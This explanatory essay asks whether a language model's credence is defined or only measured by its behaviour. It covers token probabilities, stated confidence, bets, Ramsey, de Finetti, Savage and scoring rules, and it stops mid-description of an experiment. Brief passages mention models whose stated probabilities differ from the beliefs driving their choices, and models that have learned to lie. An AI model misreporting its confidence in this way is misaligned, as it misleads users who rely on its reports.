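# Can elicited behaviour define what an AI system believes?

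## What a credence is and how one is asked of a language model

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0 that it will rain tomorrow has ruled rain out, someone with credence 1 is certain of it, and someone with credence 0.7 expects rain but isn't sure. Statisticians, economists and philosophers use credences to describe how people weigh evidence and how they choose when they don't know what will happen. In the 2020s, AI researchers began to attribute credences to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They often ask a model how confident it is and treat the number it writes as its credence. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this method, or any method based only on a model's answers, bets and choices, can settle what the model believes.

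The number in a credence measures how confident someone is in a claim, and is not part of the claim itself. Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, reports this as the view of most theorists. One reason for it is that a child can be surer of one thing than of another without having any concept of probability. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, make the same distinction when they say that being 99% confident that Paris is in France differs from believing that the chance of Paris being in France is 99%. Similarly, someone who has tossed a biased coin thousands of times may be almost certain that it lands heads 70% of the time. The 70% is then part of what the person believes, and their credence in that belief is close to 1. When a language model writes "70%", the sentence alone does not show whether the number is a credence or part of the claim.

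### Defining a quantity and measuring it

Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person or system to reveal a credence through a report, a bet or a choice. Such a procedure might either measure a credence or define it. A kitchen scale with a bent spring gives the wrong weight for flour. But if "weight" meant only the reading on that scale, the reading would be right by definition. An operational definition likewise identifies a quantity with the result of the procedure that measures it.

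The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept is synonymous with the set of operations that measure it. He accepted the awkward consequence that different operations define different concepts. Astronomers measure the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light, because they can't use a metre stick, so on Bridgman's view they are using a second concept that shares the name "length". He tolerated the shared name as long as the two operations gave the same number wherever both could apply.

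The best-known operational definition of credence comes from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who identified a person's credence with the rate at which they would bet. Titelbaum notes that this definition had difficulty with people whose betting shifts over time, because no single number fits them. Many philosophers now treat betting as one aspect of a mental state that is connected to behaviour in many other ways.

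### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random, weighted by these probabilities. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example "Who directed Fight Club?" The software might draw "David", add it to the text and run the model again on the longer text, which may yield "Fincher". The numbers that the model computes between the input text and the final probabilities are its activations.

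A setting called temperature changes the probabilities used to pick each token. At temperature 1, typically the value used in training, the learned probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. With only two possible answers, the learned odds between them are raised to the power of 1 divided by the temperature.

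Language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Post-training then changes these next-token probabilities to shape how the model answers, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Hofweber and colleagues point out that the resulting probabilities are the ones that earned a higher reward. A chatbot's probability of 0.90 on "yes" is therefore no longer a plain estimate of how often "yes" would follow in human writing.

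The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, including its own earlier output. The same network gives different answers after different text, so Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish the model, meaning the trained network, from an instance, meaning the network plus a particular text. They had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities given for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written before answering. Anyone who asks for "the model's credence" therefore has to specify a conversation and a point in it.

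### Four numbers that go by the name of confidence

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether Lake Ladoga is larger than Lake Onega, yes or no, and tries four ways to find out how confident it is. The figures in this example are invented.

- After the question, the model gives the token "yes" a probability of 0.90 and the token "no" a probability of 0.10.
- When the researcher asks how probable it is that Ladoga is the larger lake, the model writes 70%. This is a verbalized probability.
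- The researcher puts the question 100 separate times, and 82 of the replies are yes.
- The researcher offers a bet that pays 1 point if Ladoga is larger. The model buys the bet at prices up to 0.60 and refuses it at any higher price.

For answers one token long, the token probability and the share of samples should agree, because, as Keeling and Street explain, the share converges on the token probability as the number of samples grows. With a true probability of 0.90, a run of 100 samples would contain 82 yeses or fewer only about once in a hundred runs, so chance is a poor explanation for a share of 82%. Temperature is a better explanation, since at a temperature of 1.45 the odds of 9 to 1 shrink to about 4.6 to 1, which is 82%. At 0.5 they grow to 81 to 1, and about 99 samples in 100 would say yes. By changing only the temperature, a researcher can get any share between a half and one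 from the same network. Another possibility is that the model reasons in writing before it answers. The 0.90 would then be the probability of the first token of the reply, which, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) makes explicit, is not the same as the probability of the answer at the end of the reasoning.

An answer's token probability also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five models and changed only the text before each one. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. The prompt that had produced the answer asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. The average score was 0.732 after that prompt and 0.149 after the question alone.

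The gap between 0.90 and 70% could have several causes. A request for a probability is a different prompt from a yes-or-no question, and the model may favour a different answer under it. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages and found that the prompt for stated confidence and the prompt for token probabilities led to the same option only 73% of the time. The stated number also seems to depend on more than the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that these accounted for just 4.9% of the variance in the model's stated confidence in the same run. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later keep its answer than of whether the answer was right. Users often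 have no token probabilities to check the stated number against. OpenAI's API has refused to return them for some of its reasoning models, according to an error message that a developer posted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*.

The model's refusal to pay more than 0.60 does not establish its betting rate, because the example gives only the buying side. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, define a betting rate as the ratio of price to prize at which an agent would take either side of the bet, as buyer or as seller. If the model would also sell the bet at 0.60, its betting rate is 0.60. If it would sell only at 0.80 or more, it has no betting rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives imprecise opinion as one possible cause of such a gap between buying and selling prices.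 Risk aversion could also keep the buying price down.

In Smolin and Wilder's version of the puzzle, a model calls an event 60% likely and then rejects a bet on it at 2:1. A bet that gains *r* points or loses one breaks even at a probability of 1/(*r* + 1), here one third, so a model that maximized its expected points would accept. They found such mismatches in weaker models, which often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt framed the action as a bet. In the strongest models the effect had largely disappeared, and a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other responses. For stated numbers and bets, the example is therefore more typical of weak models than of the best models of 2026.

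Even so, which of the four would be the credence? The token probability comes straight from the network, with no lottery in between. But it attaches to a piece of text, and a credence attaches to a proposition, which "yes", "sure" and "indeed" all affirm equally well. Hofweber and colleagues propose a repair. Add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting to a proposition, add up those of all the ways of dissenting, and take

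credence = assent / (assent + dissent).

If "yes" had a probability of 0.90, "sure" 0.04, "no" 0.05 and "probably" 0.01, the credence would be 0.94/0.99, or about 0.95. Keeling and Street reject such a formula because it discards "probably", which is a valid answer, and they see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. The formula can also give different results for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Hofweber and colleagues themselves concede that it will not work for models that have learned to lie.

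The share of samples in which a model gives an answer may not match a credence. A person who is 70% sure and has to answer yes or no will say yes every time, so 100 yeses out of 100 are compatible with a credence of 0.7. Keeling and Street think that sampling at temperature 1 from the full distribution would remove the distortions, but they know of no positive reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. A written "70%" at least has the right form, because it is a number about a proposition. But models learn from human text how people express confidence, so they could write "70%" whether or not anything in the network corresponds to it.

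Bridgman would have said that four operations that give different numbers for the same question define four different concepts, and that it is a mistake to call them all "confidence". Anyone who thinks that one credence lies behind all four numbers needs to explain which operations distort it, and how.

### Calibration and sincerity

Researchers usually compare these numbers by how well calibrated they are. Probabilities are calibrated when events given 80% happen 80% of the time, events given 60% happen 60% of the time, and so on. Calibration is different from sincerity, which means reporting the probability one actually holds.

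A hypothetical system answers 100 questions and reports 80% confidence in every answer. Its actual credence is 0.96 in 50 of the answers, of which 48 are right, and 0.64 in the other 50, of which 32 are right. Since 80 of the 100 answers are right, the reports are perfectly calibrated, but none of them matches the system's credence. A second hypothetical system has a credence of 0.95 in each of its 100 answers, reports 95% each time and gets 70 right. Its reports are sincere but badly calibrated. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0 for the insincere system and 0.25 for the sincere one.

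Keeling and Street quote a remark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Calibration results can therefore help a user decide which number to rely on, but they don't identify the model's credence. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, for example, the calibration error in African languages was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two errors were about equal. If the better-calibrated number were the credence, the credence could be one quantity in English and another in Yoruba, which would be strange.

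Unlike calibration, sincerity also assumes that the system holds a number apart from the one it reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026) builds this assumption into its notation, with one symbol for the probability elicited from a model and another for the subjective belief that drives its choices. If the report defined the credence, the two could never differ, so an insincere report would be impossible.

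### What the credence could be

Behaviour might define the credence. On this view, someone chooses a procedure, or a pattern across many procedures, and the credence is the number it produces. If bets define it, and the model would either buy or sell a bet that Ladoga is larger for 0.60, then its credence is 0.60, and it misstated that credence when it wrote 70%.

Behaviour might instead only measure the credence. The four numbers would then be measurements of one quantity, some better than others, and a researcher could combine them. Smolin and Wilder, for example, treat belief as a hidden number and infer it from many responses at once. They leave open whether such a belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

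The credence might be an internal state in the model's activations that represents the proposition, has a strength and helps to produce the answers. Its value could be 0.85, matching none of the four numbers. Researchers would have to look for it inside the network, for instance with probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean real mental states of this sort, but in 2024 they judged the evidence for such states inconclusive.

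It is also possible that the model has no credence. Titelbaum mentions the denial that credences exist, even in people, as the most radical position open to philosophers. Applied to the model in the example, this position would make 0.90, 70%, 82 in 100 and 0.60 facts only about the text the network produces under four procedures. None of them could be an inaccurate measure of the model's credence about Lake Ladoga, because it would have none.

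## Defining belief by bets and preferences

The view that behaviour defines a credence comes from work on human decision-makers. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, described a way to measure belief. De Finetti developed his definition over the following decade, and in 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that appears to derive credences from choices alone.

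### De Finetti's definition and the Dutch book

In *Theory of Probability* (1974), de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the sure gain they judge equal to a gain of one unit conditional on the event. Suppose a ticket pays 1 euro if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If someone would swap the ticket for 0.60 euros, and just as readily swap 0.60 euros for the ticket, their credence in rain is 0.60. When the prize is one unit, the sure gain equals their betting rate.

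A person can have betting rates that don't fit together. Suppose someone's rate is 0.60 for rain and 0.60 for no rain. A bookmaker sells them both tickets for a total of 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person gets 1 back and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets like this, on which the bettor is certain to lose, a Dutch book. If the rates were 0.40 and 0.40, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the person for 0.80 and collect 1, so the person would again lose 0.20.

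When the two rates add up to 1, no combination of these tickets produces a sure loss. Let the rate for rain be *p* and the rate for no rain 1 − *p*. The person buys *x* tickets on rain and *y* tickets on no rain, where a negative number means selling. Their net gain is

(*x* − *y*)(1 − *p*) if it rains, and −(*x* − *y*)*p* if it doesn't.

For any *p* between 0 and 1, a loss in one kind of weather comes with a gain in the other. De Finetti proved more generally that a person is safe from every Dutch book exactly when their betting rates obey the rules of probability.

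The Dutch book theorem is about betting rates. A conclusion about credences requires the further premise that credences are betting rates, or at least that the two ought to match. Critics also object that a sure loss gives people a practical reason to change their bets but has no bearing on whether their opinions are accurate. Berkovitz replies in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that this objection begs the question against de Finetti, who regarded probabilities as instruments for getting by under uncertainty.

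Berkovitz also doubts that de Finetti meant to define credence by betting. De Finetti wrote that practical concepts need operational definitions, and he cited Mach, Einstein and Bridgman as models. But he explained that he meant "a definition based on a criterion which allows us to measure it", and he described a person's opinions as things that nobody can observe directly and that decisions put to the test. He also worried that bets might give the wrong number. People may not value money in proportion to its amount, they may not care enough about the bet, and a bookmaker's presence may give them a reason to hide what they think. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek point out in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that these worries make no sense if the bet defines the credence.

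In 1937 de Finetti called it "trivial and obvious" that betting reveals a person's probability. He later preferred a method that penalizes people according to how far their stated probabilities are from the outcome. Rabinowicz and Eriksson say that he wavered between defining credence and measuring it, which seems a fair reading of the texts. But if Berkovitz is right about the later writings, de Finetti, the most famous advocate of an operational definition of credence, didn't hold one in Bridgman's sense.

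### Ramsey's measurement of belief

Ramsey thought a firm belief differs from a weak one in how far a person would act on it. He rejected the idea that the strength of a belief is the strength of a feeling, because people hold their firmest beliefs with hardly any feeling. As he wrote, "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". He therefore considered proposing a bet a sound way to measure belief in principle, but an inexact one, because an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many, and some people enjoy the excitement of a bet while others dislike it.

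So Ramsey replaced money with preferences among outcomes of any kind. But a choice depends on both what a person believes and what they want, so he had to separate these two unknowns. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs how he did this.

The method starts from a proposition that the person doesn't care about, such as that there is a dust storm on Mars. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral. Offer someone who prefers sun to snow a choice between two arrangements:

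- sun tomorrow if there is a storm on Mars, and snow if there isn't;
- snow tomorrow if there is a storm on Mars, and sun if there isn't.

If the person is indifferent, their credence in the storm must be 1/2. Write *b* for that credence and *U* for how much the person values an outcome, which economists call its utility. Indifference means that

*b* · *U*(sun) + (1 − *b*) · *U*(snow) = *b* · *U*(snow) + (1 − *b*) · *U*(sun),

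and since sun and snow have different utilities, this holds only if *b* = 1 − *b*.

The storm now works like a fair coin, and Ramsey used it to build a scale of utility. Sun has the value 1 and snow the value 0. If the person would be just as happy with a guarantee of cloud as with a bet that gives sun if there is a storm and snow if there isn't, cloud is worth 0.5. An outcome that the person finds halfway between cloud and sun is worth 0.75. An observer can repeat this step to make the scale as fine as they like.

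With this scale in hand, the observer can find the person's credence in other propositions. Suppose light haze is worth 0.75, and the person finds certain haze exactly as good as sun if the government loses the next election and snow if it wins. If the person doesn't otherwise care who wins, their credence that the government will lose is

(*U*(haze) − *U*(snow)) / (*U*(sun) − *U*(snow)) = 0.75.

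De Finetti's sure gain is the same calculation with money in place of weather.

Ramsey wanted the formula to cover propositions that people do care about, so he assumed that, at every level of value, the proposition is true in some possible world. Bradley says that this contradicts the rest of Ramsey's framework. He replaces the assumption with the claim that, however good or bad a possibility is on average, some imaginable circumstances would make it exactly as good as any other given possibility. The neutral propositions are also a problem, because someone who cares about sun will care about the storm on Mars once sun depends on it. Bradley therefore requires only that the storm make no difference to how the person values other propositions. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott gives a later theorem in the same style that doesn't use neutral propositions.

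The procedure assumes that the person prefers whatever has the higher expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities weighted by credence. Ramsey admitted that this theory "cannot be made adequate to all the facts" and used it as an approximation. Bradley concludes that Ramsey was not an operationalist, even though he compared a credence to a time interval, which has no precise meaning until someone says how to measure it. Ramsey relied on a theory of how belief and desire combine, much as a person who reads a temperature off a column of mercury relies on a theory of how mercury expands. Three years later, in the 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced his psychological reading of probability with a consistency condition on the theory that people maximize expected utility.

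### Savage's theorem and the same choices from different credences

Savage imagined a person choosing among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every state that the world might be in. Taking an umbrella, for example, leads to one consequence if it rains and to another if it stays dry. He laid down conditions on the person's preferences. They must rank all the acts consistently, and a state in which two acts have the same consequence must make no difference to the choice between them. If the preferences meet all his conditions, then some probability *p* for the states and some utility *u* for the consequences reproduce them exactly. In a version with finitely many states, the person prefers whichever act *f* has the higher value of

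*V*(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over the states *s* and *f*(*s*) is the consequence of *f* in state *s*. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. Savage also proved that only one *p* will do, given that *u* depends on the consequence alone. Many economists took this to mean that choices reveal a person's credences.

That proviso matters. Suppose A is the proposition that the shops in Nora's town will halve their prices next week. Nora has credence 1/2 in A, and money is worth twice as much to her if A is true. Piet lives elsewhere, so he has credence 2/3 in A and money is worth the same to him either way. Take any option that pays *x* if A is true and *y* if A is false, and assume for simplicity that each of them values money in proportion to its amount.

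Nora's expected utility: 1/2 · 2*x* + 1/2 · *y* = *x* + *y*/2

Piet's expected utility: 2/3 · *x* + 1/3 · *y* = 2/3 · (*x* + *y*/2)

Piet's figure is always two thirds of Nora's, so they rank every option in the same order and make the same choices. If bets are settled next week, both have a betting rate of 2/3 for A. De Finetti's definition and Savage's theorem therefore both give each of them a credence of 2/3, although Nora thinks A is no more likely than a coin landing heads.

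The trick works for any probabilities, as long as none of them is zero. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, takes a second probability *q* and lets the utility of a consequence *x* in state *s* be

*u*ₛ(*x*) = (*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)) · *u*(*x*).

Multiplying this by *q*(*s*) gives *p*(*s*) · *u*(*x*) again, so every act keeps its old value. Savage's conditions constrain only preferences, which haven't changed, so they can't exclude the new pair. They do exclude some effects of the state on utility. Someone who prefers tea to coffee in one state has to prefer it in the others. But tea and coffee can both be worth twice as much in one state as in another, and no choice among Savage's acts will show it. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, concludes that even if a person really has credences and obeys all of Savage's conditions, choices of this kind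 can't show whether the probabilities from the theorem are that person's credences.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the same point with two currencies in 1990. To adapt their example to Nora's figures, suppose a euro will be worth two dollars if A is true and one dollar if A is false, and the bets are settled once the truth about A is known. Someone whose betting rate for A is 1/2 in dollars will have a rate of 2/3 in euros, because the euros they win are worth more than the euros they lose. Savage's conditions don't favour treating either currency's value as constant, so an observer could put the person's credence at 1/2 by assuming that the dollar's is, or at 2/3 by assuming that the euro's is.

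Ramsey's neutral propositions don't help. To use the Martian storm as a fair coin, an observer has to assume that the value the person places on sun and on snow doesn't depend on whether there is a storm. Baccelli points out that this is the assumption in dispute, and that choices don't support it any better in Ramsey's method than in Savage's.

Karni gets further by letting people influence the outcome. Suppose Nora and Piet can each press a button that makes A less likely, and each will receive 1 euro whether or not A is true. Piet doesn't care whether he presses it. Nora would rather not, because her euro buys more if A is true. She would be indifferent if she got 1 euro when A is true and 2 euros when it is false. An observer who finds these payments learns what money is worth to her in each case, and can then work out from her bets that her credence in A is 1/2. This matters to insurers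 because their customers can often affect the risk. An insurer may attribute credences to a customer that fit the customer's present choices but are wrong. Karni reports that when new information arrives, this insurer may offer a policy that the customer will accept but that gives them the wrong incentives.

This solution works only where the agent can influence the event, and nobody can change which of two lakes is larger. The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze, who pioneered the approach in 1961, accepted the paradox that one can define the probability of an event precisely only when the decision-maker chooses it. Baccelli shows that influence isn't strictly necessary, since the choices of some agents who don't maximize expected utility can also reveal their probabilities. For example, an agent might have a set of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected utility over the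 set. The probability used then varies from option to option, so an observer who wanted to rescale the utilities would usually need utilities that vary from option to option as well. If one rules out such utilities, choices can sometimes determine the whole set of probabilities. The problem remains unsolved for agents who maximize expected utility and can't influence the outcome. Although the programme began with the standard theory of rational choice, choices can therefore be more informative about agents who depart from that theory than about agents who follow it.

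In 2001, the decision theorist Robert Nau responded to the problem by no longer relying on choices. According to Baccelli, he held that a true probability makes sense only as a basic notion that people report in words. His view returns to the kind of evidence that Ramsey had distrusted.

When someone bets a few euros on the size of a lake, the value of money to them is unlikely to depend on the answer, and an observer who assumes that it doesn't will rarely be wrong. But the observer has to base that assumption on something other than the bets. This is acceptable if bets are used to measure credences, but it is a much more serious problem if bets are supposed to define them. Someone who defines credences by bets has to say either that Nora's credence is 2/3 or that the definition covers only people for whom money has the same value whatever the answer, and the bets alone don't show who those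 people are.

### Bettors whose bets don't match their credences

Nora bets sincerely and wants to win, but Eriksson and Hájek consider people who don't. They compare a bet to a thermometer, which can give a wrong reading without changing the room's temperature. A man who bets heavily on his local team to impress his friends has a high betting rate for a win, but he may not expect one. A puritan who thinks gambling is a sin turns down every bet, so she has no betting rates, yet she is as sure as her neighbours that the sun will rise.

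De Finetti's defenders can answer that people's dispositions to bet are what count, not the bets they happen to make. Rabinowicz and Eriksson agree that this version is more plausible, and it covers people who have never been offered a bet. It doesn't help with the puritan, who is disposed to refuse. One could force her to name a price, as de Finetti's 1937 definition does, but if she despises betting, she might name any number that comes to mind. One could also ask how she would bet if she had no scruples. But without her scruples she might have different opinions on other matters too, so those bets might not reveal the credences she actually has.

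Repairs like these also make the definition circular. It has to require that the bettor wants only to win, which excludes the man with the friends, and believes the bookmaker will pay, which excludes anyone who suspects a swindle. The definition then relies on the beliefs and desires it was supposed to replace with something observable.

Eriksson and Hájek's last objection is that defining credences as betting dispositions weakens the explanations we give by citing them. People say that a woman paid 0.60 for the ticket because she thought rain fairly likely. If thinking so is just being disposed to pay about 0.60 for the ticket, this explains about as much as saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it tends to make people sleepy. Dispositions do have some explanatory use, since we learn something when told that a vase broke because it was fragile and not because someone hit it with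 a hammer. But a credence in rain seems to explain why she bought the ticket, took an umbrella and cancelled a picnic, while a disposition to buy tickets explains only the purchase. Rabinowicz and Eriksson mention that a defender could let betting dispositions depend on beliefs without being identical to them. This restores the explanation, but it makes the belief something that underlies the disposition, and the definition doesn't identify what that is.

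The puritan is less of a problem for Ramsey and Savage, because she has preferences about weather and picnics even if she won't gamble. Eriksson and Hájek's counterexample to their views is a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He watches the clouds and expects rain, but he doesn't mind whether he gets wet. His indifference between all options is consistent with any credences. The monk is a weaker counterexample than the puritan, because puritans exist and it is doubtful whether anyone could form and revise opinions without preferring anything to anything else. Interpretationists, who hold that beliefs are whatever best makes sense of an agent's behaviour as a whole, may well deny that such a monk is possible.

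In 1956 the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a simpler proposal, that bets measure credences but don't define them. A thermometer works only within a certain range of temperatures, but that is no reason to distrust it within that range. The puritan is a counterexample to the definition, but for Jeffrey she is just someone whose credences bets can't measure. Of the replies to Eriksson and Hájek's examples, only this one succeeds. It leaves open what credences are, however, so Eriksson and Hájek reject it as an account of credence. Their objection doesn't undermine Jeffrey's proposal if he wanted only a method of measurement.

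### Bets that change the belief

Eriksson and Wlodek Rabinowicz later described what they call the interference problem, which arises even for a willing and sincere bettor who values each unit of money equally. In an example they take from Hájek, someone is 95% confident that they will fall asleep tonight, but thinks the chance would drop to 40% if they bet on it, because trying to win might keep them awake. A sensible person will then pay no more than 0.40 for a bet that pays 1, even though their credence is 0.95. Ramsey had already noticed the problem, writing that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter" a person's opinion, much as introducing a charge to measure an electric force can disturb the force.

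Rabinowicz and Eriksson state roughly what a bettor should go by. A bet on A is acceptable to buy if and only if

price / prize ≤ *P*(A would be true if I bet on it | I have the opportunity to bet on it),

where *P* stands for the person's present credences and the bar means "given that". The longer version of their argument, *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013), gives the conditions under which this equals the plain credence in A. The bet must have no expected effect on whether A is true, and the opportunity to bet must be no evidence about A.

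The sleep bet violates the condition about effects. The condition about evidence fails whenever the other party might know something the person doesn't. A stranger's offer to sell a bet on a horse suggests that the horse may be lame, and an offer to buy one suggests that it may be better than it looks. Suppose a person's credence that the horse will win is 0.50, but would fall to 0.40 on an offer to sell and rise to 0.60 on an offer to buy. They will buy at 0.40 or less and sell at 0.60 or more, so they have no betting rate, even though their opinion is precise and they don't mind risk.

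Bets on one's own actions have the opposite defect, because too many rates are acceptable. Someone who would rather stay at home than go for a run, but would run for any gain above 5 euros, will pay 50 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if they run, and will then run. They won't pay 1 euro for a ticket that pays 2, even though the price is again half the prize, so the ratio doesn't determine whether they take the bet. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn described this pattern in 1977 and concluded that people have no credences about the acts they are currently choosing between. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the same argument would rule out credences about anything a person might do in future, and people plainly have opinions about what they will be doing next year.

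A bet can also be evidence about the bettor. Someone who is confident that they aren't a gambler has some reason to doubt it if they are about to bet on it. Whether this should lower the price they will pay depends on which decision theory is right. On evidential decision theory, people should take account of what their act would indicate, while on causal decision theory they should consider only what it would cause. One bet doesn't make anyone a gambler, so on the causal theory the price shouldn't change. Rabinowicz and Eriksson concede that the gambler is no counterexample for causal theorists. The sleeper and the stranger at the racetrack are problems on either theory.

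Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argued in 2006 that a simple offer like the stranger's is not a problem, because the credence that matters is the one a person has after hearing the offer, and the bet does match that credence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the bets were meant to reveal what the person thought beforehand. They also describe a bookmaker who makes people agree to a rate before he tells them whether they will be buying or selling. Hearing this offer gives people no reason to change their credence, but they will still refuse to deal at that rate, since they suspect that he knows more than they do and will choose the side that suits him. Bradley and Leitgeb's reply fails in this case because people's betting does not match even the credence they have after the offer.

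Perhaps a person is disposed to bet at 0.50 only until someone offers a bet. Philosophers give the similar example of a wire that is disposed to conduct electricity but sits in a circuit with a breaker, which opens as soon as a conductor touches the wire. The wire has the disposition as long as nobody tests it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this argument attractive and say they aren't sure how to answer it, but they worry that the breaker would have to be there nearly all the time. If bets hardly ever show the disposition, we lose most of the original reason for defining credences by bets, which was that people can observe bets.

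Other defenders turn to imaginary bettors. Sebastian Enqvist suggested that a person's credences are given by the bets that an exact copy of them, living in another possible world, would make about this one. This solves the problem about effects, since the copy's bet on sleep can't keep the original awake, but the problem about evidence remains because the copy can still learn something from being offered a bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson object more generally that someone who adjusts the imaginary bets until they give the right credence must already have some other idea of what the right credence is. This objection seems decisive against any definition of this kind.

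Rabinowicz and Eriksson think that interference weakens Jeffrey's position too, because a thermometer has a known range, but there is no class of propositions on which bets are always free of interference. An offer might be evidence about almost anything. That is true, but the range for bets could be a set of circumstances instead of a class of propositions. An experimenter could ask about a fact that is already settled, draw the price by lot, and make sure that the person knows all this. The bet then can't affect the fact and the offer is no evidence about it, so by Rabinowicz and Eriksson's own formula, a willing bettor for whom money has constant value should pay up to their credence. The experimenter does have to know what the person believes about the draw. That would make a definition of belief circular, but it is ordinary in measurement, because people who correct an instrument for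 its surroundings always rely on things they have learned in other ways.

### Credence without a definition

Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credence is a primitive concept, one that has no definition in other terms. On their view, the theory of rational belief and decision can use credences without reducing them to bets or preferences, just as geometry can use points without defining them. None of the counterexamples counts against this position, because the puritan, the monk and the person lying awake all have credences, and their bets or choices are poor evidence of them for easily understood reasons.

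Primitivism is less useful when it isn't clear whether an agent has credences. Nobody doubts that the puritan has them. But suppose an agent pays 0.60 for every ticket because it follows a rule to do so, and we want to know whether there is a credence behind the rule. A primitivist can look at what else the agent does, but has no definition of credence that would settle the question. Rabinowicz and Eriksson would prefer to define credences by their function, as internal states that track the truth and guide behaviour, including betting. They add that this idea would need a lot of work to become a theory.

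## Scoring rules and the incentives of trained models

In the penalty method, which de Finetti came to prefer over betting, the agent states a number directly instead of buying or selling bets. Experimental economists routinely use refinements of this method, and AI developers use the same formulas to grade and train language models. The method reveals a credence only if the agent has the right motives, and a language model's motives, if it has any, are harder to establish than those of a student in a laboratory experiment.

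### Why the quadratic score rewards truth

A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which an agent that maximizes its expected score does best by reporting its credence. The best known is the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. Write *r* for the reported probability. The agent loses (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't. With a credence of *q*, the agent therefore expects to lose

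*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when *r* = *q*. Someone with credence 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7, 0.22 by reporting 0.8 and 0.30 by reporting 1.

Without the squares, the agent would lose 1 − *r* when the event happened and *r* when it didn't. Its expected loss would be *q* + *r*(1 − 2*q*), which is linear in *r*, so any agent with a credence above 1/2 would do best by reporting 1.

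Many other rules are proper, including one whose score is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to whatever happened. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) uses a general description that goes back to Savage, in which any curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that bends upwards throughout defines a proper rule. If the agent reports *r*, its expected score is the height at *q* of the straight line that touches the curve at *r*. That line lies below the curve everywhere else, so the agent does best by reporting *q*. The gap between line and curve at *q* is the expected score that the agent loses by misreporting, which for the quadratic rule is (*r* − *q*)².

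Economists call a procedure incentive compatible if truthful reporting is the agent's best policy, given assumptions about what the agent wants. A scoring rule is incentive compatible only if the agent wants a good score, understands how its report affects the score (or trusts someone who explains it), is neutral towards risk in the score, and gains nothing else from the report.

Many people are not risk neutral. Suppose someone receives 1 dollar minus the quadratic loss and values money by its square root, so that each extra cent matters less than the one before. If their credence is 0.8, their best report is about 0.74, because a less extreme report makes the two possible payments more equal. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, trace two remedies to Savage. One is to keep the payments small, and the other is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. The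 agent either wins the prize or doesn't, so on the standard theory only the overall chance of winning matters, whatever the agent thinks of risk.

### People who know the rule

A scoring rule that pays in chances of winning a prize should get a truthful report from anyone who wants to win and can work out which report gives the best chance. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested such a rule on students in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the software told the students the odds of a red or a blue urn, for example 8 in 10 for red, then picked one at random and asked for the probability that it was red. Because the experimenters had set the odds, they knew what an honest and attentive student should report, which they wouldn't have known for a belief formed in private. A student who reported *r* won 8 dollars with probability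 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the urn was red and 1 − *r*² if it was blue.

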